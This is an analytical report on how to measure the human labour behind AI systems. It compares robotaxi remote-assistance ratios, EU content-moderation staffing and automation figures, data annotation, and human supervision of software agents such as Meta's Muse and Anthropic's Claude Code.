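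No one could have predicted this crash from the staffing figures. The amount of help a fleet receives depends mostly on which situations its software recognises as difficult. When the software is wrong but confident, the car may do something dangerous without adding to the staff's workload. A developer could raise its ratio by making its software too confident, at least until the consequences became obvious.

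### Tesla and the empty seat

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025. It has told Senator Markey more than most companies have about what its remote staff are allowed to do. When he asked how many operators worked at each location, Tesla named two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but gave no staff numbers.

Tesla's operators have wider powers than Waymo's. They can change a car's path or destination, restart its systems, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves at up to 10 mph. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool that lets a specially trained member of its Event Response Team prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road. The car moves at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle, and Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

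Remote driving changes what a staffing ratio would mean for Tesla, because driving a car even a quarter of a mile at 10 mph occupies an operator for a minute and a half. Such drives will add little to Tesla's staffing if they are as rare as the company says, but if they are common, it would need many more operators than a service whose staff only answer questions. Outsiders cannot tell how common they are without a request rate or a staff count.

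Tesla's first robotaxis carried an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the driving. In January 2026 the company began removing these monitors from a small number of cars in Austin. This mattered for safety because nobody in the car could intervene, but it did not show that each car needed less than one person's attention. Someone watching video from an office, or following in another car, could still spend a whole shift on a single robotaxi.

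Tesla's letter contains some evidence against one watcher per car. The company says its remote operators monitor a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it, which describes a pool like Waymo's. But the description covers only remote assistance operators, and outsiders cannot check whether employees with other job titles also watch the cars.

The size of a robotaxi fleet is better evidence of autonomy than an empty driver's seat. Tesla's operators spend about 7.5 hours of each shift at their desks, or 37.5 hours over a five-day week, so watching one car around the clock would take about 4.5 employees. For 50 cars that is 224 people, which a company with more than 100,000 employees could easily afford while it tested a new service. For 3,000 cars it is more than 13,000. A small driverless fleet could therefore have almost any level of human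 attention, but one watcher per car becomes very expensive in a large fleet.

Waymo passes this test easily. Even if an average of only 1,190 of its cars are on the road at once, the lowest estimate above, 70 people cannot be giving each car undivided attention. These figures rule out the popular suspicion that a person is secretly driving every car, but staff could still be helping the cars briefly and often.

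### Pony.ai and Baidu

Pony.ai has reported 20 vehicles per remote operator and aims to reach 30. That would cut the maximum operator time available to each vehicle from three minutes per hour to two. Some of the improvement in the ratio would come from a growing fleet, however, because operators would spend less time idle.

The passage in Human Progress concluded that Waymo's 43 vehicles per assistant put it well ahead of Pony.ai. That conclusion depends largely on which vehicles Pony.ai counts. If Pony.ai counts only vehicles in service, the comparable figure for Waymo is between 17 and 34, and the two companies may be roughly level. If Pony.ai counts its whole fleet, as Waymo does, the gap is real. Part of the gap could still come from Waymo's larger pool of assistants, or from staffing habits in China, where regulators long limited companies to about three vehicles per operator.

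Baidu, whose Apollo Go is one of the largest Chinese robotaxi services, has used remote drivers, who sit at consoles with a steering wheel and pedals and can take control when a car cannot continue by itself. In its letter to the senator, Waymo contrasts its own practice with that of unnamed American and Chinese companies that use "remote teleoperations".

Remotely driving a car out of a difficult spot for five minutes takes as much of an operator's time as answering ten 30-second questions. A service with remote drivers could therefore report the same ratio of operators to cars as one that gives only advice, while handling far fewer requests. It is not obvious which fleet should count as more autonomous, because the one with fewer requests needed people to drive its cars.

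### Motional's falling share

Motional has reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026, but it has not published a staffing ratio. In its letter, the company attributes the fall to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, and presents it as a measurable improvement in performance.

The mix of requests changed, but the total could have risen or fallen. Suppose that in 2022 Motional's cars sent 100 requests over some distance, 90 about obstacles and 10 about other things. If the other requests stayed at 10, obstacles could make up 6% of the new total only if they caused fewer than one request over the same distance, and the total would have fallen by 89%. If obstacle requests instead stayed at 90, the other requests would have to rise to 1,410 for obstacles to make up 6%, and the total would be 15 times as large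 as before.

Motional's explanation fits the first possibility far better, and a fifteenfold increase would be strange for a company that had improved its software. But the letter does not give the total, and the cars' working conditions may have changed too. According to the senator's report, Motional typically operates with a human supervisor in the vehicle. That supervisor may handle some problems that an empty car would have to refer to the company's remote centre in Las Vegas.

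The share still shows what the remaining help is for. If the software now handles most stationary obstacles, assistants will be spending their time on other problems, such as unusual traffic controls at pick-up points. These may take longer to resolve than a badly parked van, and if so, Motional's need for staff would have fallen less than its number of requests.

Zoox has given no staffing figure either, but its letter says that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, brings in more of them, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Staffing and the number of cars in service therefore affect each other. When demand for help is heavy, Zoox could keep its ratio within limits by offering fewer rides, and the ratio would not show the lost rides.

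The table sets the published figures beside the work that each company's remote staff may do. Ratios are in vehicles per worker.

| Company | Date | Figure | Who is counted | What the helper may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43 | Remote assistants on duty, including the Event Response Team, against the whole fleet | Answer questions and suggest paths; specialists may prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
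| Cruise, from the New York Times | Late 2023 | 0.67 | Everyone employed to run the service | Many different jobs, including remote assistance |
| Cruise, from the company | Late 2023 | 15 to 20 | Remote assistants on duty | Give the car guidance |
| Pony.ai | By early 2026 | 20, with a target of 30 | Remote operators; unclear whether parked vehicles count | Not stated with the figure |
| Tesla | March 2026 | No staffing figure | Nobody | Advise, change the route, nudge the car, and as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph |
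| Motional | March 2026 | No staffing figure; requests about stationary obstacles fell from 90% to 6% of the total | Requests, not people | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
| Zoox, Aurora, May Mobility and Nuro | February and March 2026 | No staffing figure | Nobody | Give guidance that the vehicle's software may reject |

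## What do counts of content moderators and data annotators show?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest social media platforms to report how many people moderate their content, how many moderation decisions the platforms make and how many of those decisions are automatic, while robotaxi companies can mostly choose what to disclose about their support staff. But a count of moderators is weaker evidence of how much human help a system needs than a count of remote assistants. A car that needs help stays in the road until someone deals with it, whereas a platform keeps running when nobody reviews a post, so a company can cut its moderators whether or not its software is ready to replace them.

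### Filters, queues and appeals

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automatic tool. Rate limits stop accounts from posting faster than a person plausibly would. Matching software compares new uploads with content Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes the copies. AI classifiers estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule, even if nobody has posted anything like it before.

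Depending on the estimate, the software leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a queue for human review. Posts that users have reported join the same queue, and software puts first the posts that are spreading fastest, are most likely to break the rules and would be the most serious violations. Users can appeal if their post is removed or if a post they reported stays up.

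The company decides how many posts its moderators review by setting the threshold for automatic removal. Suppose a filter finds 1,000 suspicious posts. It rates 600 of them as at least 95% likely to break the rules, 200 as 90 to 95% likely, and 200 as less likely. If the company automatically removes only the first 600, people must review the other 400. If it lowers the threshold to 90%, they review 200, and the automated share rises from 60% to 80% even though the filter is no better. If the filter's estimates are right, the change halves the reviewing but wrongly removes about 15 posts that a person might have kept.

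### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest reporting rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight of these platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period in which all had to use the same template. Each platform reports its number of moderators by language, its moderation actions, its use of automation and the accuracy of its automated systems. It must also send a record of each action to a public database, which received 630 million records from the eight platforms in those six months.

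The reports often do not match the database, although they should. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, while the database contained 169 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible given that X acted on the same day that users posted the content.

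The staff figures may count a moderator who speaks three languages three times. YouTube also listed 6,024 moderators whose work does not depend on language, without explaining what they do.

Meta's figures for the first half of 2025 include several possible headcounts. Its table of reviewers by language adds up to 7,932 for Facebook and Instagram combined. About 4,600 more people worldwide review material that needs no particular language, such as nudity, and Meta puts its whole safety and security team at around 40,000. Most of the 7,932 work in Spanish or Portuguese. Meta lists 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and only 635 for German, even though Facebook has more users in Germany than in Spain. The most likely reason is that the Spanish-language teams also cover Latin America. Dividing European decisions by the 7,932 would therefore leave out the work these reviewers do for other regions.

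### The figures for TikTok, Meta and YouTube

The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* put the automated share of TikTok's removals at 93.8% for the second half of 2025, and it was 94.1% in the following six months. Meta's count fell later, by nearly a quarter. Social Media Today reported about 7,700 moderators in March 2026 and about 5,900 in the next report.

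The table uses two standard measures of error. Precision is the share of a filter's removals that were correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content the filter found.

| Platform and period | Moderators for the EU | Actions and automation | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, first half of 2025 | 26% fewer than in September 2023 | 27.8 million removals | 99.2% accuracy |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 112 million removals, 93.8% automated | Precision 97.6%, recall 93.8% |
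| TikTok, first half of 2026 | 3,738 | 104 million removals, 94.1% automated | – |
| Meta, first half of 2025 | 7,932 | 23.8 million posts removed from Facebook, 81% automated | 35% of appeals against those removals succeeded |
| Meta, second half of 2025 | About 7,700 | 228 million actions on Facebook and Instagram | Facebook: precision 96%, recall 52%. Instagram: precision 97%, recall 73% |
| Meta, first half of 2026 | About 5,900 | AI did 50% of content review | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, worldwide |
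| YouTube, second half of 2025 | 6,024 not tied to a language | 30 million actions on users' content | Precision 86%, recall 0.15% |

Few of these rows are directly comparable. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of that year. The total then quadrupled, at least partly because TikTok began counting comments. Meta's 23.8 million covers only posts that it removed from Facebook, while its 228 million also covers closed accounts, advertisements and posts that it showed to fewer people.

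YouTube reported that its filters had an accuracy of 98.9% but a recall of 0.15%. Under the usual definition of recall, the filters missed nearly all the posts that broke the rules. Both figures can be true of the same sample because most posts break no rules, and a filter that never removed anything would be right about all of those. YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way, but high accuracy would still be poor evidence that a filter can work alone.

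### How many decisions per moderator?

For a content filter, the nearest equivalent to cars per assistant is decisions per moderator. In the first half of 2026, TikTok made 104 million removals with 3,738 moderators, or about 27,800 per moderator. But people reviewed only 5.9% of those removals, about 6.1 million, or 1,640 per moderator. Over 130 working days, that is about 13 a day.

Moderators of short videos presumably look at far more than 13 posts a day, since a count of removals excludes the posts they review and leave up, the appeals they hear and their checks of the filters' work. These totals don't include the number of posts that reach a human, which would be the equivalent of a robotaxi's request rate.

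The number of decisions per moderator also depends on which official count of decisions is used. For the second half of 2025, TikTok's 3,674 moderators average about 30,500 decisions each using removals, 46,000 using the public database and 70,400 using the actions in its DSA report. These averages include every moderator employed. If TikTok staffs every hour of the week evenly, only about 890 of its 3,738 moderators are on duty at a time.

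Changes over one year are a little more informative. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, removals that involved a person fell from about 6.9 million to 6.1 million, while TikTok added 64 moderators. Its filters handled a slightly larger share of removals, but it may still have needed as many people.

### What the automated share leaves out

Facebook's automated share depends heavily on spam. In the first half of 2025, spam made up 46% of the posts Facebook removed in the EU, and software removed nearly all of it. Without spam, the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. If the amount of spam had doubled and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen to 87%.

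| Type of post removed from Facebook, first half of 2025 | Removals | Automated share | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |

Facebook's filters could remove spam with almost no human help, but people still made most of the decisions about threats and bullying, where the meaning depends on who is talking to whom. A single autonomy figure for Facebook's moderation would average over tasks that have little in common.

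Appeals succeeded more often in the two most automated categories, which is some evidence that software made more of the doubtful decisions. However, people may also be more willing to appeal when Facebook removes a holiday photograph than when it removes a threat, and some successful appeals concerned removals from earlier periods.

Reversal rates are hard to interpret because most people never appeal. Facebook received about 2.3 million appeals against post removals and restored 786,000 posts, equal to 35% of the appeals but 3.3% of the number of posts it removed. Across all platforms, the European Commission counted 165 million appealed decisions since the DSA began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Neither figure includes errors that nobody contested or harmful posts that the filter missed.

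The number of reviewers also does little to explain how often Meta reverses automated decisions. Its overturn rate for automated removals on Facebook was 24.7% in Maltese (one reviewer), 20.6% in Spanish (3,045 reviewers) and 5.9% in Slovenian (13 reviewers). A low rate can mean that the filter is good, that few people appeal or that the company rejects appeals it should accept.

Outside bodies see some of the errors that a filter makes when it fails to remove a post. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes under the DSA, overturned platforms' decisions to leave reported hate speech online 70% of the time between April 2025 and March 2026, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The rate was 83% for TikTok and 58% for YouTube. These rates cover only decisions that someone chose to dispute, so they are not error rates for all posts.

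### The cuts of 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and reduce its "reliance on third-party vendors for content enforcement" (quoted by RTÉ). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as one of those vendors.

A much larger number, 90%, appeared in June in the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The headline refers to staff, but the plan seems to be narrower. Citing the Financial Times, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) describes a goal of having AI handle more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. Meta could reach that goal and still keep much more than a tenth of its moderators, because the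 remaining posts would probably take the longest to judge and other formats would still need people.

Hutchinson also reports Meta's statement that AI was already doing 50% of its content review. A year earlier, software had made 81% of Facebook's post removals in the EU. The 50% figure seems to cover reviewing that people used to do, while the 81% figure includes spam and copies that nobody would have reviewed by hand. The lower figure therefore probably doesn't mean that Meta's automation got worse.

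TikTok has also continued to cut jobs. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes how the platform is reducing its "front line" of moderators as it moves to AI-first moderation. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports layoffs affecting hundreds of workers at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving elsewhere.

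Meta and some of its employees disagree about how the change affected the quality of moderation. In November 2026 several employees told the Guardian that it had gone badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also said the AI struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that wrongly punished users found it harder to get help. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations.

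Both accounts could be true. An average across all posts could improve while decisions in smaller languages got worse, and Meta's overturn rates already varied widely by language before these cuts. The employees are anonymous and have reason to dislike the layoffs, but they are the ones who see the difficult cases. Meta's result comes from its own tests, and comparing AI with reviewers on the same posts would not detect whether users had lost a person to hear complicated appeals.

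Meta's published measures do not show a collapse. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 gives precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Nudity became less common on Facebook, which Meta credits to its use of large language models. Violent and graphic content became more common on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

At 91% precision, about one enforcement decision in eleven was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a more flattering figure for late 2025, when the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true because the second is a share of all content, not of enforcement decisions. If a platform removes 1% of posts and 9% of those removals are mistakes, it has wrongly removed 0.09% of all posts.

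Meta also relies on moderation staff to measure how common violating content is, by having reviewers label samples. When it changed their training in late 2025, the measured amount of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta thought the new labelling explained the apparent increase. It has since begun using AI to help with these measurements too. This change comes at about the same time as the moderator cuts, which will make it harder to compare results from before and after the cuts.

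### Why a falling headcount is ambiguous

Better filters are one plausible reason for having fewer moderators, and there is some evidence that TikTok's have improved. Between 2023 and early 2025, the share of violations that it detected automatically rose from 49% to 90% for mental and behavioural health and from 38% to 77% for youth safety, according to Social Media Today. Its moderation staff fell by 26% over roughly the same period. However, these are shares of the violations that TikTok found, so they would also rise if staff cuts meant that people found fewer. Dismissing every moderator would raise the automated share of removals from 94.1% to 100% without any improvement in the filters.

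Looser rules also reduce the work, because neither filters nor moderators have to act on posts that the rules now allow. In January 2025 Meta dropped some of its restrictions on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. It also announced that it would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them, instead of searching for them automatically.

A platform can also review fewer posts without changing its rules. On Facebook, reports of bullying fell by about 30% and reports of hate speech by about 19% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. There may have been less abuse, or users may have spent less time on Facebook, as Social Media Today suggests. Users may also have stopped reporting abuse. Any of these would leave moderators with fewer posts to review. On Instagram, reports of terrorism-related content rose by almost 38% over the same period,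 so Meta's moderators did not have less work in every area.

Sometimes a count falls because the work has moved to other people. A count based on job losses in Ireland and Spain would fall even if people in another country now reviewed the same posts. The DSA count might not fall, because Meta sorts its reviewers by working language rather than location. Work can also move to unpaid people. In the United States, Meta has replaced its outside fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections to one another's posts. These users are not support staff under the definition used here, but they do work that Meta used to pay for, so the switch does not make the software more autonomous.

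To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many posts people reviewed, under which rules, and how much harmful content remained afterwards. If headcount fell while the rules stayed the same and independent samples showed no increase in errors, that would be good evidence that the software had improved. TikTok's and Meta's figures do not yet meet that standard, though the volume their filters handle shows that software does most of the routine moderation.

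### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Moderators work on the posts that users see, but outsiders can find it hard to tell whether some other workers behind AI systems are doing operating or training labour. Amazon's Just Walk Out shops are the best-known example. Customers take what they want and leave without going to a till, and the system uses cameras and sensors to work out what to charge them.

In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon's automatic checkout system relied on more than 1,000 people in India, and that in 2022 people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Many readers concluded that remote cashiers were doing the work. Amazon rejected that description, saying that the staff mostly labelled shopping data to train the software and checked only a small minority of purchases, where the software could not reliably identify what a customer had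 taken.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because "reviewed" could mean that a worker watched the video of a sale to correct the customer's bill or to label it as an example for the next version of the software. The shops were not very autonomous if most of the 700 reviews were corrections or approvals that the bill had to wait for, but if most were labelling, the software may have been charging nearly everyone by itself.

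The two jobs differ in whether today's output would change if the worker stopped. If a customer's bill would be late or wrong without the reviewer, the reviewer is doing operating labour and belongs in the staffing ratio, but if the same bill would go out at the same time without the reviewer, the reviewer is doing training labour. For Just Walk Out, the useful figure would have been the share of bills that waited for a person or changed after a person looked at them. Neither the 700 in 1,000 nor Amazon's "small minority" is quite that figure, which is close to what Senator Markey asked robotaxi companies for.

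The test classifies workers by what their work does, not by their job title. Someone called an annotator who corrects bills is an operating worker, and companies that sold this kind of hidden work as AI have faced fraud cases.

### When one decision does both jobs

Content moderators often do operating and training labour at the same time. When a Facebook reviewer removes a post, they also label it with the rule it broke, and Meta uses these labels to improve its classifiers. If the reviewer stopped, the post would stay up today and the classifiers would have one fewer example to learn from. The test classes this as operating labour because today's output would change, but Meta is also paying for better classifiers later.

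Matching software makes the overlap larger. Once a reviewer has found that a video breaks the rules, the software can remove thousands of copies without help, and each removal counts as automated even though a person judged the video. If every reviewer stopped work, the software would go on removing old videos while new ones spread. The word "today" in the test matters because automatic removals would hardly change over a few hours, but over some weeks the filter would fall behind as people found new ways to break the rules.

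Other review work clearly fails the test. Before launching a new classifier, Meta runs it without letting it act on anything, and reviewers check what it would have done. Those checks don't affect any user's post. But these reviewers may be counted together with those who clear the live queue, so Meta could employ more reviewers during a large software change even as its filters needed less daily help.

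### The annotators that AI developers hire

AI developers hire annotators to write example answers, rank a chatbot's replies and mark its mistakes. If the annotators all stopped work tomorrow, the chatbot would answer questions just as it does today. Nearly all of their work is therefore training labour and should not count towards a staffing ratio.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, provided something close to an experiment in September 2025. Business Insider reported that the company had laid off about 500 people from an annotation team of roughly 1,500, and that it planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Grok went on answering its users. If annotators counted as support staff, Grok would have had a third fewer of them overnight and would have looked much more autonomous, with no change to the software. The planned expansion would then have made it look less autonomous,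 when the aim was to make it more capable.

Current totals for the whole annotation workforce are hard to find. The DSA's staffing rules cover content moderation, so they do not require AI developers to count their annotators. Many annotators also work part-time through outside contractors, and one person may work for several developers. Adding up the contractors' figures would therefore count some people more than once and count part-time workers the same as full-time ones.

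Counts based on job titles also miss some of the work. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) links to the newsletter's earlier report that Meta had forcibly assigned software engineers to data labelling before a round of layoffs. A count of annotators would leave those engineers out, although they were doing the same job at a much higher salary. Hours of labelling would measure training labour better than headcount, but even a complete count would measure how much a developer was investing in its next model rather than how much help its current one needed.

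## How many people stand behind deployed software agents?

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, such as writing code, answering customers or booking travel. Staffing ratios work poorly for these agents because both the agents and the people supporting them are hard to count. Unlike robotaxis, agents can be copied in seconds, and a copy may run for only a few minutes. The person who helps an agent is also often its customer, who isn't paid as support staff.

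### What counts as one agent?

Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes several ways of running coding agents. In the simplest, a programmer gives one agent one job. A programmer can also run several agents side by side, each in its own copy of the code. In the most automated arrangement, a controlling program assigns jobs from a backlog to agents, and the programmer steps in only when something fails. If that program starts 50 agents over a morning but never runs more than five at once, the programmer could correctly claim to be supervising one system, five agents or 50 agents.

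Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) nevertheless proposed a "human-agent ratio" for companies whose staff work alongside agents. Managers would set it by asking how many agents each role needs and how many people it takes to guide them. A company with too few agents per person wastes some of what both could do, while one with too many leaves people unable to judge the agents' work properly. That upper limit is much the same idea as fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich defined for robots.

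Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries about their plans and attitudes, but did not give a measured value for the ratio. For example, 36% of leaders and 21% of other employees could see managing agents becoming part of their own or their team's work within five years. Microsoft treats the ratio as a choice for managers, so a company could raise it by deploying more agents, even if those agents did not work well alone.

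A year later, Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) reported that the number of active agents in its Microsoft 365 office software had grown fifteenfold in a year, and eighteenfold in large companies. An agent counted as active if someone used it on at least one day in a 28-day period, or if it completed one run by itself. An agent that somebody tried once therefore counts the same as one that runs every night. The growth also doesn't show that each person supervises more agents, because the number of people using them may have grown just as much.

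### When the customer does the supervising

Millions of people outside Meta supervise Muse, a personal agent that the company launched in September 2026. They ask it to shop, send emails or book travel, and it keeps working after they close the app. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent within about six weeks, and that a quarter of them used it daily.

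According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) adds that each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

If Meta had 1,000 support workers on duty for Muse, the staffing ratio would be 10,000 agents per worker, more than 200 times Waymo's. But that ratio would leave out users, who provide nearly all the human attention the agents receive. If users counted as supervisors, the ratio would stay at one however good Muse became, because each user has one agent.

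Even the count of "one agent" is debatable here, because Meta runs a second agent, called Sentinel, on each user's virtual machine. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel asks the user for permission when necessary. Counting Sentinels would double the number of agents per person, although they do some of the checking that users might otherwise do.

If Muse's 2.5 million daily users each spent two minutes a day answering its questions and checking its work, together they would spend about 83,000 hours a day, equivalent to about 10,400 people working eight-hour shifts. A staffing ratio would exclude all of this time because nobody pays these users.

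Some of that time would not count as help. A robotaxi passenger who gives an address isn't helping the car to drive, and a Muse user who prefers the blue coat to the green one isn't making up for a weakness in the software. A user who notices that Muse has picked the wrong size is helping. Approving a purchase is partly help because it guards against mistakes, but the average Muse purchase costs more than $200, and many people would want a say in spending that much even if the agent never made a mistake.

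### Human minutes per completed task

A better measure for software agents is human time per completed task. It does not depend on how many copies of the software did the work, and it can include customers' time as well as employees'. An example is Cruise's 24 to 48 seconds of help per twenty-minute ride.

Take a programmer who spends six hours a day supervising two coding agents. Each task needs 30 minutes of the programmer's time: five to describe it, five to answer the agent's questions and 20 to check the code. The programmer can therefore finish 12 tasks a day, and each agent does six, one an hour.

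The programmer then switches to a tool that splits each task among ten agents, some of which write code while others test it. Twenty agents are now running instead of two, ten times as many per person. But the programmer still spends 30 minutes on each task, describing it, answering questions and checking the code, and still finishes 12 tasks a day.

If the programmer had instead kept two agents but moved to a version that worked twice as fast and needed half as much help, the programmer would have finished twice as many tasks, but the number of agents per person would not have changed.

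| Arrangement | Agents per person | Tasks finished per day | Human minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Each task split among ten agents | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| Two better agents | 2 | 24 | 15 |

Fan-out would also not show the improvement in the last row. The old and new agents both need a person for half the time they spend on a task, so both have a fan-out of 2. Olsen and Wood saw a similar effect in reverse, when slowing down their robots raised the number one person could handle.

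Human minutes per task can mislead too. The total has to include time spent on failed attempts. If an agent gets 20 minutes of help on each of ten tasks but finishes only six, the human time is 33 minutes per completed task. Task size also matters, since people tend to give better agents bigger jobs. Thirty minutes of help is 17% of a job that would take a person three hours, but only 8% of a job that would take six. Where someone can estimate how long the whole job would take by hand, that percentage is probably the best single number, because it measures autonomy almost directly.

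### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company could follow whole sessions. The rest came from the service that other companies use to build agents on Anthropic's models, where Anthropic could see only individual actions. Its model Claude classified the data because privacy rules stopped the researchers from inspecting it themselves.

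Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

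Turn length is only a rough guide to autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and a harder task makes the turn longer. Turn length also measures how long the agent works, not how long a person spends supervising it. During a 45-minute turn, the user might watch the whole time or do something else.

Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new ones. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

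Anthropic's explanation, which seems plausible, is that newcomers check each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the same software would look more autonomous as its user gained experience if we counted approvals, but less autonomous if we counted interruptions.

The most experienced users also used the agent unusually often. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start, so some of the difference between them and newcomers may have little to do with learning.

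Among agents that other companies had built, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. A complex task could still take far more human time in total, because it contains many more actions. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, which makes the agents look less autonomous than they are. It noted that people might check an agent's work later, where the company could not see, which would make the agents look more autonomous than they are.

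### Why does the agent stop?

Claude Code stops to ask its user questions more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic's sample of 500,000 completed turns suggests why it stops. In 35% of stops, the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for passwords or other access in 12% and for approval before acting in 11%.

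Many of these stops are weak evidence of what the software can do, since even an excellent human contractor would need the password. Offering a choice is harder to classify, because the agent may be unable to tell which approach is better, or the answer may depend on what the customer wants. The reasons people gave for interrupting the agent are slightly more informative. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, which is much closer to the kind of help that autonomy is supposed to remove. But 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements.

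The number of actions an agent takes per prompt also varies with the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions by the agent. A prompt led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert.

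Experts and novices do different kinds of work, which accounts for part of this gap. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. So people who understand the task better appear to get more unassisted work out of the same software. Their sessions also succeeded more often. A company could therefore reduce the help its agents need by training its staff, or by giving the agents to people with more expertise.

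The study also divided decisions into planning, such as what to build, and execution, such as which files to change. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. If every user decision counts as help, the agent did less than half of the planning, but if planning is the customer's business, like choosing a taxi's destination, the agent did most of the job.

### How much autonomy do people leave unused?

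Anthropic concluded from its February study that its models could work with more autonomy than people were giving them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". If so, the amount of human supervision would overstate how much help the agents needed.

The longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so users seemed to be giving the agent more freedom for other reasons, such as growing trust or more ambitious projects. Anthropic also compared its usage data with tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

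That comparison shows less than it seems to. METR's five hours is how long the task would take a person, and the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent can do several hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the two figures could describe equally difficult tasks. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable. Also, if long runs succeed only 50% of the time, a user who checks on the agent after ten minutes is not being overcautious, because checking may save a lot of wasted work.

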